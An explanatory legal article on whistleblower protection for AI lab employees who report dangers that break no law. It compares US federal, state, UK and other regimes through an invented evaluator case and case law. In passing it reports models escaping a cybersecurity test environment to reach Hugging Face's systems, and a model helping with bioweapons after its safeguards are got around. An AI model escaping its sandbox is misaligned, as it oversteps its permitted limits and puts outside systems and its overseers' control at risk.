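# Whistleblower protection for reports of danger when no law has been broken

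## Danger and law-breaking as two grounds for protection

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who can act on it. A whistleblower statute forbids the employer to punish the employee for that report. Such punishment, called retaliation, can be dismissal, demotion, a withheld promotion or a threat of any of these. An employee who suffers it can usually sue the employer or complain to a government agency, and can win money or the old job back, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI.

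In most of the United States, a private employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason, and no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Legislatures limit that freedom to dismiss workers by protecting reports on a list of subjects they most want to hear about. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, most of these laws require that the report concern an appropriate topic and that the employee follow the established reporting procedure.

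So the list can matter more than the gravity of what the employee has seen. A report of a minor matter on the list has the statute behind it. A report of something much worse that is off the list may leave the employee with no statutory protection at all. (Some US courts will still step in where a dismissal offends a clearly established public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that employees and even their lawyers find it hard to predict when.)

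In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added a list of protected subjects to *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B*, which names crimes, breaches of legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to health or safety, environmental damage and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The list did not name sexual harassment until April 2026. Before then, a worker who reported it had to argue that the report came under one of the other headings, as the UK government's *strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet* explains.

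### Violation-based and danger-based categories

Two kinds of entry on these lists matter for people who work on AI. A violation-based category protects an employee who reasonably believes that someone has broken, or will break, a law, rule or regulation. A danger-based category protects an employee who reasonably believes that health or safety is at risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. In both, a belief is reasonable if the employee actually holds it and has reasonable grounds for it, even if it proves mistaken.

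New York's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law § 740, includes both grounds in a single sentence, which a state court quoted in *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025). The statute covers any activity, policy or practice of the employer that the employee reasonably believes to be dangerous or against the law.

| | Violation-based | Danger-based |
|---|---|---|
| New York's wording | "is in violation of law, rule or regulation" | "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" |
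| What the employee needs | grounds for thinking that someone broke a rule | grounds for thinking that a serious hazard exists |
| A dangerous act that breaks no rule | not covered | covered |
| A harmless act that breaks a rule | covered | not covered |

The "or" between those two clauses is fairly new. The older text, which the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King reproduces in *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required a violation that itself "creates and presents a substantial and specific danger". An appellate court was still quoting that version in 2017, in *Starikov v. CEVA Freight, LLC*. Except in cases of health care fraud, an employee then had to show both a violation and a danger. An amendment that took effect in 2022 separated the two, making "substantial and specific danger" a ground for protection on its own.

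California's general whistleblower statute has no clause covering danger, and most of the companies that build the leading AI models have their headquarters in the state. *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), in Counsel Stack's edition, protects an employee with reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of a statute, or "violation of or noncompliance with a local, state, or federal rule or regulation". The UK list includes both breach of a legal obligation and danger to the health or safety of any individual.

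Legislatures have decent reasons to prefer violation-based protection. Somebody with authority has already decided that the conduct is wrong, and a court can compare what happened with a written rule. Under danger-based protection, the court has to judge how serious and how likely a hazard was, often in a technical field, and employers cannot easily tell beforehand which complaints the law protects. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced AI models would let a company acquire a rival's methods by hiring its staff, and that public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. It suggests keeping the danger test broad and, if necessary, protecting only reports to a designated government office. That would solve most of the secrecy problem but do little to help employers tell which dangers count as "substantial".

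### Regulatory density

How much a violation-based whistleblower law protects depends on how many specific, binding safety rules outside that law apply to an industry, because fewer rules mean fewer breaches to report. The number of such rules can be called the industry's regulatory density.

Railways are heavily regulated. Federal rules govern track, brakes and hours of work, and the Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railroad employees who report violations of federal safety law. A track inspector who finds a dangerous defect can probably find a rule that it breaches, so a violation-based law protects the inspector nearly as well as a danger-based one would. In an industry without such rules, an identically worded whistleblower statute would give almost no protection to someone with equally good evidence of an equally grave hazard. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing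 Law*, a guide to best practice in drafting such laws, that an employee cannot report a violation when no law exists to violate. They count only a few US states with a danger standard as an alternative.

The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an AI company whose internal tests show that a model, after a little manipulation to get around its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a member of the testing team wants to tell the government. Unless the release breaks some law, § 1102.5 does not protect that employee. California has since passed an AI-specific statute, SB 53, which covers some reports of this sort, but § 1102.5 still works as the Institute describes.

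The amount of law that covers a concern can also vary within one company. In June 2026 a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in California and claimed that the company had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says his concerns included safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of the chatbot Grok, according to the summary in Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. These are one side's allegations. Under a violation-based statute, a complaint about bias can be tied to more rules than a complaint about safety, because a large body of law forbids discrimination and much less law addresses whether a chatbot is safe.

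How much a law-breaking test protects employees depends on more than the number of specific rules in their industry. The reasonable-belief standard helps a little because an employee can be wrong about whether a breach occurred and still be protected, but it is hard to form a reasonable belief about a rule that nobody has written. General law also applies to every industry, though how far it covers AI is disputed. On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block their development of AI models, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If the court sides with the nonprofits, existing law already forbids much of what these companies do. Until it rules, an employee who calls the same work illegal is relying on a contested legal theory.

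An AI developer may publish a safety policy and then release a model without following it. Bommasani and colleagues observed in June 2025 that this might clearly create a risk without violating any existing law. SB 53, enacted later that year, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so some departures from those frameworks are now reportable violations of law. The observation still largely holds where SB 53 does not apply.

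Trade secret law also favors reports of law-breaking over reports of danger. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who gives an official confidential test results because they are alarming, without suspecting a violation, does not get this immunity.

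### The Right to Warn letter

AI staff drew public attention to this problem on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a Right to Warn about advanced AI. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

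OpenAI had required departing staff to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

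The letter's signatories also said that AI companies hold much private information about the risks of their systems, with only weak duties to share some of it with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. They argued that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, they wrote, because it focuses on law-breaking, and much of what worried them was "not yet regulated". They were making the point about regulatory density from experience in their own industry.

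The complaint was too broad as a description of whistleblower law in general. It fitted California, where OpenAI is based, but it fitted the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, much less well. Health and safety had been a separate ground for protection in the UK since 1999, and New York had made danger a separate ground two years before the complaint. The signatories asked companies for four commitments rather than a change in the law: no agreements that forbid criticism over risk; an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body; a culture that tolerates open criticism; and no retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed. All four concern "risk-related" criticism or information, and none requires a breach of law. In effect, the signatories wanted danger-based protection by voluntary promise, which would protect staff only at companies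 that made the promise and kept it.

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its right to complain to a supervisory authority covers only infringements of the Act. In California, SB 53 added protection for certain AI staff who report danger. Sayidali and colleagues give its threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Federal policy in the United States remains largely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give the government early access to new models, but it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). A House bill that would make reviews compulsory dates only from November 2026. That month, Congress had still not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would make danger a federal ground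 for protecting AI workers who report it, according to *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a frontier safety bill, was being rewritten. American AI companies work under more rules than in June 2024, but few of those rules govern how they test models before release.

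### An invented case: the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company tests the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The agents are supposed to stay inside a sealed network, but she finds that they can reach the open internet. As far as she can tell, no agent has used the connection yet. No statute or regulation forbids the test, and the company's published safety policy does not mention network access.

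She tells her manager. The tests continue, and she writes to a government office. Two weeks later the company dismisses her and cites her performance.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current US law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body.

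The evaluator has a weak claim under a law that protects only reports of violations, because she has no breach to name. A danger-based law gives her a case, but its strength depends on four questions, and an unfavorable answer to any of them can defeat it.

1. **Is she covered?** Some statutes protect only government staff, and some protect employees but not contractors. Her answer may differ between London, San Francisco and New York.
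2. **Is this danger enough?** Nobody has come to harm, and she cannot say how likely harm is. She can say exactly what the fault is and which tests it affects.
3. **Was the recipient right?** She told a manager and then a government office. A law may protect one of those reports and not the other, and a call to a journalist would raise harder problems.
4. **Was the report the reason for the dismissal?** The company says that it was her performance. Sayidali and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind: in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

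## Which danger-based laws cover which AI lab employees

Whether a danger-based law covers an AI evaluator depends mostly on who employs her and where she works. If a tester at a government agency and a tester at the company that built a model ran the same test on it, federal law would clearly protect only the government tester for reporting a danger.

### US federal staff

Section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids federal officials to retaliate against an employee or job applicant for disclosing evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which it lists separately from violations of law. Private-sector workers in aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining have federal whistleblower laws for their own industries, as Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, but workers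 at AI companies have no such law.

Section 2302 covers civil servants at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that tests leading AI models. It does not cover everyone who tests AI for the government. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, for example, so staff there must rely on the contractor statutes. Section 2302 also excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, along with posts that the government has excepted from the ordinary civil service because they involve making or advocating policy. If an agency reclassified an evaluator's post this way, she could lose the protection even if her work stayed the same.

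The Whistleblower Protection Act may not protect a government evaluator who reports only that a private lab's model is dangerous. In *Aviles v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not protect a tax official who reported alleged fraud by a private company when no government wrongdoing was involved. That case concerned law-breaking, and a court might treat danger differently, but an agency could raise the same objection against the evaluator. She would have a stronger claim if she reported that her own agency knew of the danger and did not act on it.

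### Staff of federal contractors

Most people at AI labs work for private companies, and their federal protection depends on whether the company does business with the government. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code covers employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees of most civilian agencies. Section 4701 of Title 10 does the same for the Department of Defense and NASA. Both forbid the employer to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for giving certain recipients evidence of listed wrongs, including "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

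The defense statute probably does not require the danger to be related to the contract. It lists danger in its own subparagraph, which does not mention contracts, while the subparagraphs on mismanagement, waste and law-breaking all refer to Defense Department or NASA contracts, grants or funds.

The civilian statute is less clear because it lists all the items in one sentence. Danger comes just before violations of law "related to a Federal contract", so a company could argue that this phrase limits danger too. The grammar suggests otherwise, because courts normally attach a trailing phrase to the item next to it. Mismanagement, waste and abuse of authority also each have their own link to federal contracts or money, which would be unnecessary if the phrase applied to the whole list. The company would have a stronger argument from the rest of the statute. An employee who suffers retaliation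 complains to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", and it is hard to say which agency is involved when the danger lies in a product that no agency has bought.

The better reading is that a lab with a federal contract may not punish an employee for reporting any substantial and specific danger, even one in a model the government does not use, because neither statute limits protection to people who work on the government's project. A court might still require some connection to that project, so an employee whose report concerns the system the government bought has an easier case.

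#### Which labs count as contractors

In July 2025 the Defense Department's chief AI office announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, made deals that year for federal use of the same four companies' chatbots. The contractor statutes therefore appear to cover much of the industry.

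A lab could still dispute coverage based on the details of its government agreements. The Defense Department made OpenAI's award to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and a researcher may work for a different company in the group. The award was also an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement for developing prototypes that federal law distinguishes from contracts and grants. Section 4701 defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency", so a company could argue that an other transaction agreement does not make it a contractor. A lab that sells to agencies through a reseller could similarly dispute whether it is a subcontractor or only a supplier.

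Awards also end, so a list from 2025 does not establish who was a contractor on the day of a particular report. The Defense Department, for instance, fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of its models. Agencies must ensure that their contractors tell staff in writing about these rights, so a notice from the lab may be a clue that its employees are covered. A lab that has sent one will find it awkward to argue later that the statute does not apply.

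The contractor statutes have an advantage over many state laws for the people they cover, because no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive the rights they give. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey response from an AI employee who believed that going to the government would have breached signed confidentiality agreements. Under these statutes, such agreements could not take away the right to make a protected disclosure. An arbitration agreement may still affect where a dispute is heard, since a federal appeals court held in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) that section 4712 does not stop an employer from enforcing one.

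#### Exceptions

Neither statute applies to the intelligence agencies. They also do not protect a contractor's employee whose disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or who discovered the information while providing services to one. They therefore do not protect a lab employee who finds a dangerous flaw while adapting a model for the National Security Agency. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects such employees when they report a substantial and specific danger, but only if they report it to someone on a short list of intelligence officials, inspectors general and members of the congressional intelligence committees. The civilian statute does not give anyone a right to disclose classified information.

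The remaining exception is for government orders: an employer may not retaliate at an official's request unless the request is a mandatory directive within that official's authority. This exception has become more important since President Trump signed Executive Order 14438 on 20 November 2026. The order requires contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agencies of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold material that the government considers privileged. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), the order does not address employees and cannot override the whistleblower statutes, but no court has considered whether an instruction under it could count as a mandatory directive.

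#### The contractor bill

A bill before Congress would remove several of these doubts. The Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, on 21 May 2026. The text reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026) gives danger its own clause in both statutes, which would largely end the argument about the civilian wording. The bill would also protect contractors themselves, and former employees who made their report before they left. It would delete the intelligence exceptions and the exception for mandatory directives, and bar employers from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute to waive an employee's rights. It would keep the limit on disclosing classified information.

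The House debated the bill on 30 November 2026. Members of both parties supported it and it passed a voice vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill Held* (2026). Representative Grothman, who had brought the bill to the floor, then objected that a quorum was not present, and the House postponed the question. This is a common way to get a recorded vote, so the delay does not indicate opposition.

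The bill has little time left, because any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The House schedule in Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) lists it "as amended", and if the House passes a different text, the Senate must agree to the changes. A House bill of the same name, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (H.R. 5578), has been on the Senate's calendar since July.

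### States with a danger-based category

An employee whose company has no federal contract depends on state law. New York's Labor Law § 740 covers private employers of any size. An amendment that took effect in 2022 added a separate danger-based category and extended the law to former employees and to independent contractors who work in the employer's business and have no employees. A freelance red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, could therefore use it.

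Since 1 January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who disclose information in the good-faith belief that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" (quoted by the Institute for Law & AI). It is broader than New York's law in one respect, because it covers a danger only to the company's own staff, while New York requires a danger to the public.

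The Maine Whistleblowers' Protection Act is older than either and, as written, broader. It protects a good-faith report of a condition or practice that the employee reasonably believes would put anyone's health or safety at risk. The danger does not have to be "substantial" or "specific". Few frontier AI staff work in Maine, so the Act matters here mainly as evidence that an American legislature can write such a rule for private employers.

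Some other states offer partial protection. Colorado protects workers, including many independent contractors, who raise a reasonable concern about a significant threat to health or safety in the workplace, even if no rule has been broken. That would help a technician who reports faulty wiring in a data center, but probably not a colleague who reports that a model gives good advice on making pathogens, because that threat is to people outside the building. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act protects employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, a practice that is incompatible with a "clear mandate of public policy" on health or safety. The employee does not have to show a violation but does have to identify an official source for the policy, so a lack of rules can limit this Act too.

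Many more states protect reports of danger by their own public employees.

### California

California's Government Code protects state employees who disclose a condition that may significantly threaten the health or safety of employees or the public, if their purpose is to remedy it. A state employee who evaluates AI systems for a California agency can therefore be protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law, a protection that Labor Code § 1102.5 does not give private-sector evaluators.

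The Institute for Law & AI calls California Labor Code § 1102.5 the most important existing whistleblower law for frontier lab staff, and it is strong in most respects. It covers public and private employers, and it protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, as well as those who refuse to take part in illegal activity. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows otherwise, so some people a lab calls contractors may also be covered.

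Section 1102.5 also protects a disclosure whether or not it is part of the employee's duties. This matters to safety researchers and red-teamers, who routinely report risks in their work. Ganz and Koch warn that employers in some states can argue that such a person was merely doing the job and made no protected disclosure. Under the California rule, an evaluator who reports a breach of law in her regular test results is protected.

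Two other California laws reduce the gap. Labor Code § 6310 protects complaints about employee safety, but it helps little when the people at risk are outside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and the Harvard law student Ben Gantt notes that it is unclear who fits that description. Someone who tests models for hacking ability probably does, but an engineer who comes across the same fault while fixing a billing system probably does not.

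### Workers in the UK

The British list of protected subjects, which the Employment Rights Act 1996 calls relevant failures, applies to both public and private employers. Coverage therefore depends on whether the person is a "worker". Section 230 defines workers as employees and anyone else who has contracted to do work personally, unless the other party is a client or customer of that person's own business. For whistleblowing, section 43K adds people that definition might miss, such as many agency workers and some trainees.

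A London lab's permanent researchers are plainly workers, and so is a tester whom an agency supplies to the lab. A consultant who has her own business and sells a report to several labs may not be a worker. Volunteers, unpaid advisers and job applicants to private companies usually fall outside the definition. The Court of Appeal refused to extend the protection to an external job applicant in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025). Employees dismissed for making a protected disclosure can claim unfair dismissal, whatever their length of service. Other workers can claim for any detriment, including the end of their contract.

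OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have offices in London. Having an American parent company doesn't affect whether the Act covers someone who lives and works there. Courts ask whether the employment has a strong enough connection with Great Britain, a test the Supreme Court applied in *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012), and ordinary work in a London office easily meets it. Under section 204, the Act applies even if the contract chooses California law. Section 43J makes a confidentiality clause void so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

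Section 43B covers relevant failures in the UK or abroad, so a London researcher may report a danger in a test that colleagues are running in San Francisco. Those colleagues do not gain British protection just because their employer belongs to a London-based group. Someone who splits the year between the two offices, or works remotely from a third country, would have to argue that their connection to Britain is strong enough.

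Government evaluators in Britain are better protected than some of their American counterparts. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the UK government, is part of a government department, and the Act covers civil servants but not people who work for the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

### The evaluator in three cities

Suppose the evaluator has a counterpart in each of the company's London, New York and San Francisco offices. All three sign a memo to management about the agents' open network connection, and the company dismisses them for it.

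The London evaluator's coverage is the simplest to establish. She is an employee, and danger to any individual is a relevant failure, even if the agents run on servers in another country. She must still show that her belief was reasonable and that she reasonably thought her report was in the public interest, but she does not have to show that the company broke a rule.

New York's statute also covers the employee and lets her rely on danger alone. Its test is stricter, because the danger must be to the public and "substantial and specific". No agent has yet used the connection.

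Section 1102.5 would protect the San Francisco evaluator only if she reported a breach of law. Her best argument might be that an agent loose on the internet could break into other people's computers, which the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids. But the agents have not left the network, and the Act punishes intentional access, so a court could easily decide that she had reported a hazard rather than a violation. SB 53 probably covers someone in her job, but she would have to connect the fault to a catastrophic risk.

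Her position would change if the company were a federal contractor covered by section 4712 or 4701. She could then rely on a substantial and specific danger, as her New York colleague can, and the confidentiality agreement she signed on her first day could not waive that right. Whether she has a case might therefore depend on a federal purchasing decision unrelated to her work. The London evaluator could not count on the contractor statutes, because US courts presume that federal laws apply only inside the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, but she needs them less.

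If all three instead work for an outside firm that tests the company's models, the New York and Illinois statutes may not protect them when they report a danger at the company, because those statutes concern activities of the reporter's own employer. The British list and the danger wording in the contractor statutes have no such limit. But these laws mainly protect testers against their own employer, and would not usually stop the AI company from ending the testing firm's access to its models.

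### Other countries

AI companies also employ people in countries with their own statutes, and most of the countries in the table below protect private-sector employees who report danger. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers private employers and a wide range of people, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants, but it protects only reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields. A breach includes both unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The directive can therefore cover a report that a company is exploiting a loophole, but not a report of a danger that no rule addresses.

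Member states may go further, and Ireland and France have. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 has a list much like the British one. The Act excludes matters that the worker or employer is responsible for detecting, unless the employer's own conduct is involved, so an evaluator who reports what her own company is doing keeps her protection. France's Sapin II law of 2016, as amended in 2022, protects people who report a threat or harm to the general interest, a category wider than health and safety, but it excludes defense secrets.

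Australia's Corporations Act 2001 applies to companies and protects reports from employees, officers, suppliers and suppliers' staff. New Zealand's Protected Disclosures (Protection of Whistleblowers) Act 2022 covers public and private organizations. Canada's federal Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act has wording close to the American standard but applies only to the public sector. At a private Canadian lab, section 425.1 of the Criminal Code protects researchers from punishment by their employer only when they report an offense to law enforcement.

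| System | What a report of danger must concern | Does it reach private employers? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | danger to the health or safety of any individual | yes |
| France | a threat or harm to the general interest | yes |
| Australia (Corporations Act) | conduct that represents a danger to the public or the financial system | yes |
| New Zealand | a serious risk to public health, public safety or any individual's health or safety | yes |
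| Canada (federal) | a substantial and specific danger to life, health or safety, beyond the normal risks of a public servant's job | no |
| EU Directive | no danger-based category; the report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field | yes, for breaches only |

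## Testing a report against the UK health and safety ground

The London evaluator is a worker, and she sent the memo she signed to her own management, the easiest recipient to justify. Her claim therefore depends on whether the memo was a qualifying disclosure, the Employment Rights Act's term for a report whose content and supporting belief meet the test in section 43B. An employment tribunal would decide. Tribunals do not bind one another, but they must follow the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, and the Court of Appeal above it. Most of the detail of the test comes from a handful of judgments by those two courts.

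### The list and its misleading label

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 inserted section 43B with six grounds, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 has since added a seventh, sexual harassment:

- (a) a criminal offence
- (b) a person's failure to comply with a legal obligation
- (c) a miscarriage of justice
- (d) endangerment of the health or safety of any individual
- (da) sexual harassment
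- (e) damage to the environment
- (f) deliberate concealment of information about any of the above

Each ground covers past, present and likely future events. The 2025 Act did not change the wording of ground (d), danger to health and safety. The government's *Employment Rights Act 2025* factsheet names only that heading for earlier reports of sexual harassment, which suggests how far people had stretched it.

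The Act calls these matters "relevant failures", but the label does not add a requirement of fault or breach. *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B* defines the relevant failure as "the matter falling within paragraphs (a) to (f)". The word "failure" suits a crime or a broken contract but describes danger poorly, because people can be in danger when nobody has failed at anything. The Act probably uses the term for convenience, since later sections need one short term when they tell tribunals to consider, for example, how serious the matter is and whether it is continuing.

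Lord Borrie, who promoted the 1998 Bill, also treated danger as separate from law-breaking. *Whistling to no avail; Protected disclosures post Kilraine v Wandsworth LBC* (Lewis and Bowers, 2018) quotes a speech in which he described the Bill's subject as "crime, other kinds of illegality, danger to health or safety". A nurse who reports that rising floodwater threatens a hospital's generators can therefore rely on ground (d) even if the hospital has followed every rule.

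### Danger compared with breach of a legal obligation

Ground (b) is very wide. *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says that the ground includes breaches of statute, contract and common law duties such as negligence. British employers also have general statutory duties to protect staff and the public from risk, so far as is reasonably practicable. Many dangers are therefore also breaches, and a claimant can argue both grounds. This probably explains why few decisions rest on danger alone.

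Unlike the health and safety ground, ground (b) requires the worker to have believed that somebody was breaking, or was likely to break, a legal obligation. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2017), a managing director used a broker's computer screen to deal with an outside trader without saying who he was. The broker objected that this was wrong and that her clients did not like him pretending to be her. Her claim failed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a worker need not identify the obligation precisely, but that believing the conduct is wrong is not enough, since conduct can be immoral or contrary to guidance without being unlawful.

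Lewis and Bowers criticize this approach. They argue that if a worker honestly believed somebody was breaking the law, a tribunal should be free to find the belief reasonable because of an obligation she had not thought of. The point remains arguable, but a worker who relies on ground (d) can avoid it, because she needs to have had a danger in mind but need not have been able to name a rule.

Ground (d) is narrower in another way, because it covers only the health or safety of individuals. HSE includes employees, patients, consumers and members of the public, so the people at risk can be strangers to the company. But a threat to money, privacy or a company's data counts only if it also threatens somebody's health or safety. An AI agent that escapes onto the internet might steal files from a retailer, which endangers nobody, or it might disable a hospital's records system, which could endanger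 patients. The evaluator's memo is stronger if it mentions the risk to hospitals.

Tribunals hearing ground (d) claims ask their questions in a fairly settled order. In *Mr W Odell v North Yorkshire Council*, an Employment Tribunal case, the claimant said he had reported a danger to a mental health assessment team and a patient. The judge listed the issues as whether he had disclosed information, whether he believed the disclosure was in the public interest and whether that belief was reasonable. The next issues were whether he believed the information tended to show danger and whether that belief was reasonable.

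### Information and bare allegation

The leading judgment on what counts as information is the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018). Karen Kilraine managed education projects for a London council. In December 2009 she wrote to a senior officer complaining of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". In June 2010 she emailed a human resources officer to say that her line manager had not supported her when she raised a safeguarding issue at a school. The council suspended her while it investigated whether she had made unfounded allegations against colleagues and dismissed her for redundancy the following year.

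The employment tribunal struck out both disclosures because it thought they contained allegations and therefore no information. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning because a statement can be both an allegation and information. Lord Justice Sales wrote that a disclosure needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show one of the listed matters. Ms Kilraine still lost. Her letter was too vague, and although her email had enough facts, they concerned one manager's reaction on one day, while the duty she eventually relied on was the council's duty to have proper general arrangements for safeguarding.

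The judgment borrows an example from an earlier case about the state of a hospital. "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" is information, and so is a report that needles were left lying around yesterday. "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is too general by itself, but it is enough if the worker says it while showing the manager the needles on the ward. A claimant who relies on such context must explain it in the claim, so that the employer can dispute it.

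The evaluator's equivalent of the general complaint would be "our test environment is unsafe". A memo that identifies the connection, the agents that could use it and the tests affected would almost certainly pass. It does not matter if her manager already knew about the fault, because the Act treats drawing someone's attention to information they already have as disclosing it.

Lewis and Bowers think that even the *Kilraine* standard is too strict for a first warning. They imagine a nurse who tells managers that a named doctor is putting patients at risk, asks for an urgent meeting and holds back the details until he knows whether the hospital will keep them confidential. A court could call that a bare allegation and leave him unprotected if the hospital punished him before the meeting. They would count his statement as information about what he believes and use the reasonable belief test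 to decide whether it was enough.

The article's view has some support in earlier decisions. In *Western Union v Anastasiou* (2014), a sales manager told an internal investigation that his employer had about a 30 percent chance of meeting a published target for new locations, or 70 percent if it outsourced sales. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that these estimates were information because they came from his knowledge of the business. An expert's estimate of risk can therefore also count as information. It is less certain that the vague first warning would count, because tribunals must follow *Kilraine* rather than the article.

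### A reasonable belief that may be wrong

A reasonable belief can be protected even if it is mistaken, but for a few years British courts made an exception for mistakes about the law. In *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that a worker had no protection if the legal obligation he had in mind did not exist, however reasonable his mistake.

The Court of Appeal removed that exception in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Mr Babula, a college lecturer, learned from students that his predecessor had separated Muslim students from the others and had said he wished for an attack like September 11 in London. Mr Babula reported this, believing it was criminal incitement to hatred. The tribunal struck out his claim because incitement to religious hatred was not then an offence. The Court of Appeal restored it and held that a belief can be reasonable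 even if the facts turn out to be false, or are true but do not amount to a crime.

*Babula* matters most to workers who report law-breaking, because they can be wrong about the law. Someone who reports danger doesn't have to judge whether a law was broken, but can still be wrong about the hazard. A technician who reports a gas leak is protected even if the smell turns out to come from a drain, as long as it was reasonable to suspect gas, but not if he knew there was no leak.

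What is reasonable depends on who is reporting. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), a specialist in obstetrics and gynaecology accused hospital colleagues of failings in patient care, and his claim failed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said that insiders' views deserve respect because they often know far more than outsiders, but that a tribunal should also judge insiders by what they know. It gave the example of a healthy young patient who dies during a routine operation. A lay observer could reasonably think that somebody had been negligent, but a surgeon who knew the risks of the procedure and what had happened in the operating theatre might have no reasonable basis for thinking so.

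Because of the evaluator's expertise, a tribunal would probably take her seriously when she says that an agent could use the connection. It would also expect her to have checked what a competent evaluator checks, such as whether a firewall further along blocked the traffic. A receptionist who overheard the testers talking would not need to make that check.

Decisions on section 100 of the same Act support the same approach. That section protects employees who leave or refuse to return to work in the face of danger, or who take steps to protect people from it. Employment Cases Update's *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* reports that a tribunal had rejected an employee's claim because his employer had investigated and preferred a witness who said there was no risk. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal should have asked what the employee reasonably believed, which the employer's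 disagreement did not settle.

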